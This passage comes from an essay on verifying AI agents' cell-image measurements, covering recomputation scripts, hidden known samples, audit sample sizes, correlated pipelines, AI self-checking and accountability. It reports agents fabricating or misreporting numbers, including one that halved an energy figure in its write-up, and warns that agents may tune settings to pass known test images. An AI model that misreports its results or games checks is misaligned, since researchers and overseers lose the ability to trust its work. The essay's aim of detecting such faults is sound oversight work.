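The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is less reassuring for a laboratory than for a software company, because customers often complain when software fails, but nobody complains about a cell count that is 20% too low.

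The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) reports that having a robot mix, heat, stir and filter samples lets researchers run 5 to 10 times as many experiments as would be practical by hand. If the number of people stays the same, each experiment will get a tenth to a fifth as much of their attention, unless the laboratory changes what they check.

### Checking the files instead of the write-up

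A supervisor with little time will naturally read the agent's report. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that polished prose no longer separates good work from bad, since anyone can now generate it, and that peer reviewers should mostly ignore it. Scores for good procedure are not a much better guide to quality, because in *BIABench* even a biologist's scores didn't predict which results were right.

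Some reports contain numbers that no code produced. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that removed half of the connections in a small neural network to save energy. The agent reported an energy use of about 596 picojoules, but its results file had 1,191.4, the same as before the change. The agent had apparently halved the number while writing the report.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which coding agents delivered fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases the testers inspected. Agents have improved since then. The paper also notes that nearly all such evidence comes from expert review or a single AI judge, and it reports no known study comparing these verdicts, claim by claim, with those of people who hadn't seen them. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but the remedy takes so little effort that it is worth using anyway.

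That remedy is a short script, written separately from the agent's analysis, that recalculates every number in the report from the delivered table. The script should also count the images, cells and groups and compare the totals with what the laboratory supplied. This would have caught the 596 picojoules and CopilotJ's missing nuclei. It wouldn't have caught Codex's count of 1.2 protein spots per nucleus, when the reference count was 36, if the report and table contained the same wrong number.

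An agent's log and code can reveal more than its paper, such as that the agent tried ten analyses and reported the one with the clearest effect. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that AI auditors detected four kinds of faulty research practice much better when they had the logs and code as well as the paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that AI reviewers who see only the text can't tell whether it matches the actual results.

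Outsiders often can't get these records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that 83% come with public code, but only 38% come with execution records and the random seeds needed to repeat a run exactly. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) advises keeping the data, scripts and output so that other people can recover the result without the AI. In image analysis, this means having the agent write an ordinary program that produces the final number. Rerunning the program should give the same result, even if the agent would choose a different method next time.

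### Hiding known samples among the data

A laboratory can check an agent's measurements by mixing images with known contents into the folder it gives the agent. These images should have ordinary file names and look like the rest. Once the agent has finished, the laboratory compares the agent's measurements of the planted images with the known answers, then removes those images before calculating the final result.

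| Planted image | Expected result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field with normal background | Zero cells | Outlines drawn around noise |
| Beads of certified size | The certified size | Wrong pixel size or shifted boundaries |
| Crowded field that people have counted | The hand count | Merged cells |
| Second copy of an image, turned upside down | The same count as the first copy | Unstable settings |
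| Hand-counted image from each treatment | The hand count | Errors that differ between groups |

Hiding which images are the test matters even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. An agent that knows may adjust its settings until the test images come out right, and those settings may not suit the other images. People who know may also take more care over the test images. The planted images should be unpublished too.

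A single hand-counted nucleus would have exposed Codex's error. But planted images don't show how often an agent fails in the rest of the study, because the laboratory chose them for their known contents. Estimating that failure rate requires a random sample of the study's own images, which the laboratory can also use to correct the result.

People should count that sample before they see the agent's numbers, which could sway them as the wrong advice swayed Vicente and Matute's volunteers.

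A laboratory can test its human checkers in the same way. If it plants 30 faulty outlines among those a person reviews and the person catches 20, they probably miss about a third of similar faults in real data.

Running the agent again is another check that takes little work. If three runs give 60, 61 and 95 cells per image, at least one of them is wrong, and someone should look at the outlines. Averaging the three would hide the problem. Three similar counts would show that the agent is consistent, but not that its counts are correct.

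### How many results to check

Suppose a share *p* of an agent's results is wrong, and a person checks *n* of them at random. If the errors are independent of one another, then

chance of meeting at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of results are wrong, checking 59 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. When a checker finds no errors in *n* results, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/*n*. With no errors in 59 checks, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%, and with none in 300, below about 1%. If the checker finds one error in 59 checks, the limit rises to about 8%.

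An audit of this kind estimates how reliable the agent is, but it leaves most of the errors uncorrected. If 50 of 1,000 results are wrong, 59 random checks will find about three of them and miss about 47. The laboratory then has to find what caused those three and rerun everything the same faults could have affected.

The formula also assumes that the checker recognizes every error. If checkers recognize only some of them, the laboratory needs more checks for the same 95% chance of finding one:

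| Share of results that are wrong | Checker recognizes every error | Recognizes two-thirds | Recognizes one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 149 |
| 5% | 59 | 89 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 448 | 1,497 |

The middle column is roughly what Vicente and Matute's results would suggest, since people followed about a third of the AI's wrong advice. For some errors, the checker has almost no chance of noticing the problem. If the agent used the wrong pixel size, every outline will look right on the screen, and visual checks will never reveal that all the areas are 10% too large, though a planted bead would reveal it the first time.

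Detecting errors that affect every image takes far fewer checks, provided the checker measures something instead of just looking. Suppose the agent misses 10% of cells on average, and its error varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Counting the cells in about ten images by hand gives an 80% chance of detecting the undercount. If the agent misses only 5%, the laboratory needs to count about 34 images for the same chance.

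Errors that affect only one condition are easier to catch by checking some results from every condition than by sampling at random from the whole study. Suppose a study tests 20 drugs with 50 images each, and one drug makes the cells clump so badly that every count for it is wrong. Those images are 5% of the total, so 59 random checks would probably include at least one of them. Checking one image per drug would certainly include one, with only 20 checks. On average, a random sample of 59 would also leave about one of the 20 drugs unchecked.

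If the clumping ruined only half of that drug's images, one check per drug would have an even chance of missing it. Five checks per drug, or 100 in total, would have a 97% chance of including at least one bad image from that drug. The same reasoning applies to days, microscopes and separate runs of an agent. Fifty images that one agent analyzed with the same bad setting reflect a single mistake, so a laboratory that uses an agent for many studies should spread its checks across the runs.

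### When two pipelines agree and are both wrong

A second pipeline can check every image, which people can't. But if the two pipelines make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that the results are correct.

Suppose two pipelines are each wrong on 10% of images. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1%. Now suppose each is still wrong on 10%, but 6% of the images have nuclei so dim that both pipelines miss them, and the rest of their errors are independent. Both are then wrong on slightly more than 6% of images. If the pipelines give matching answers whenever both are wrong, about 1% of the images on which they agree are wrong in the first case and about 7% in the second. A laboratory that looked only at disagreements would never check the images with dim nuclei.

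Pipelines can share a fault for many reasons. Their developers may have trained them on labels from the same person, or two agents with different names may both use Cellpose with its default settings. The images may be out of focus, or cells may overlap in the tissue, so even two very different programs could undercount by similar amounts.

Language models may also miss the same problems as one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, with 45 scientists judging the comments. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of comparisons, while two human reviewers did so in 3.4%. Some of this overlap may come from AI reviewers noticing the same real problems, so it doesn't prove that they miss the same ones. It does suggest that a second AI reviewer adds less than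 a second human one.

A laboratory can reduce the overlap by giving the second agent only the raw images and the question, and by using a different language model and segmentation tool from the first agent's. A method that doesn't use images, such as flow cytometry, is even better.

### The case for letting agents do the checking

Human checking also has serious limits. Experts disagree about which cells to count, and they get tired and skip steps. A person might look at 50 of the 100,000 outlines in a study, while an agent can inspect them all. There is good evidence that AI reviewers find real problems that people miss. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, 81.8% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct.

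*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports on trials of a Google reviewing tool at two computer science conferences, in which 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. But the tool mainly examined arguments, which can be checked for gaps without knowing how many cells were in a dish.

*AutoLabs*, a June 2026 paper on a PNNL system of the same name, provides the most detailed evidence on self-checking in a laboratory. A chemist describes an experiment in ordinary language, and language models turn the description into instructions for PNNL's robot. The team tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, ten times each, and compared the instructions with correct ones written by people.

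AutoLabs can check its instructions in two ways. In guided checks, the model goes through a list of common faults, such as wrong units or missing delays. In unguided checks, it reviews the whole procedure for any mistake, up to five times. Unguided checks reduced errors in the amounts of chemicals by 37% in the simplest version and by more than half in the others. They also tended to add unnecessary steps, such as pouring the water in several portions. Guided checks did more to get the steps right.

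Part of the improvement may have come from using a better checker. The unguided checks always used a reasoning model, even when a weaker model had written the instructions. All the models in the test are old, so current ones might make fewer mistakes.

Neither kind of check removed all the errors. In *Inside AutoLabs*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) quotes the lead author, Gihan Panapitiya, as saying that the checks can repeat until the system is confident that no errors remain. But whatever caused a model's error can also make it confident in the wrong answer. In one test experiment, the chemist wanted to add a substance as a 1% solution, and the weaker models treated the solution as the pure substance. A checker that misread the request in the same way would find the arithmetic correct and approve the result.

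People had mixed success too. A systems engineer who knew the robot well improved the results in most experiments, but still overlooked missing stirring commands, caps on the wrong plate and a delay that made the timers useless. Three data scientists who knew little chemistry made the instructions for the simpler experiments worse than those the system produced alone. That result is weak evidence of how well nonexperts catch mistakes, because the researchers had told them only to answer the system's questions and not to correct it.

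The engineer mostly fixed problems with concepts and calculations but missed routine details, most of which a checklist can cover. This supports having software do the tedious checks while people make the judgments that depend on knowing the experiment. But only one expert took part, and AutoLabs plans how to prepare samples, not how to measure them. An agent that checks cell outlines would still need something reliable to compare them with, either planted samples or hand counts.

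### Who should be answerable?

An AI agent can't be held accountable for a wrong measurement, so responsibility has to stay with people. The author who puts the measurement in a paper is the natural choice, because that person decides whether to use it and can usually get the raw images. The agent's developer should have narrower responsibilities, such as disclosing known faults and recording which version ran.

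Vicente and Matute note that the European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas, but that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision. Such rules probably wouldn't cover an ordinary cell count in a research laboratory anyway.

Making someone responsible for results accomplishes little if they have no time to check them. Technicians in the study of cells growing on beads needed 10 minutes per image, and at that rate an audit of 59 checks would take almost 10 hours. Someone with four hours a week for auditing could do about 20 of these a year. If a laboratory's agents produced 200 studies in that year, that person's signature on each one would mean very little. People took years to settle what A-Lab's robot had made in 17 days, which shows how far checking can lag behind production.

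He and his colleagues advise companies to plan for review as carefully as they plan for output. They recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking what people no longer look at. A laboratory could do the same by recording, next to each result, who checked it, how many images they counted and how many errors they found. The person responsible also needs the authority to hold back a result.

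How much people check should depend partly on how easily an error could change the decision. Suppose a laboratory will pursue a drug only if it kills more than 20% of tumor cells. If the agent measures a 60% fall in the number of cells, the true fall could be as small as 20% only if the share of cells the agent detected was half as large in treated dishes as in untreated ones. Checking a few images from each group would probably reveal such a large difference. If the agent measures a 22% fall, the true fall could be 20% if the share detected was only 2.5% smaller in treated dishes, and ruling that out could take thousands of hand-marked cells. Repeating the experiment with a different method might then take less work.

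It should also depend on what happens next. One reasonable scale would be:

| Use of the number | Checks |
|---|---|
| Choosing which drugs to test again | Script that compares report and table, planted samples, a few hand counts |
| Main result of a paper | All of these, plus repeated runs and a random hand-checked sample from every condition |
| Treating patients or starting an expensive trial | All of these, plus a second method and a checker from outside the team |

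Even in the first row, the laboratory should take some of its hand counts from the drugs the agent rejected. It will test the promising drugs again, so it will probably discover most of the false successes. It won't retest the rejected drugs, so it may never discover that the agent rejected a good one.
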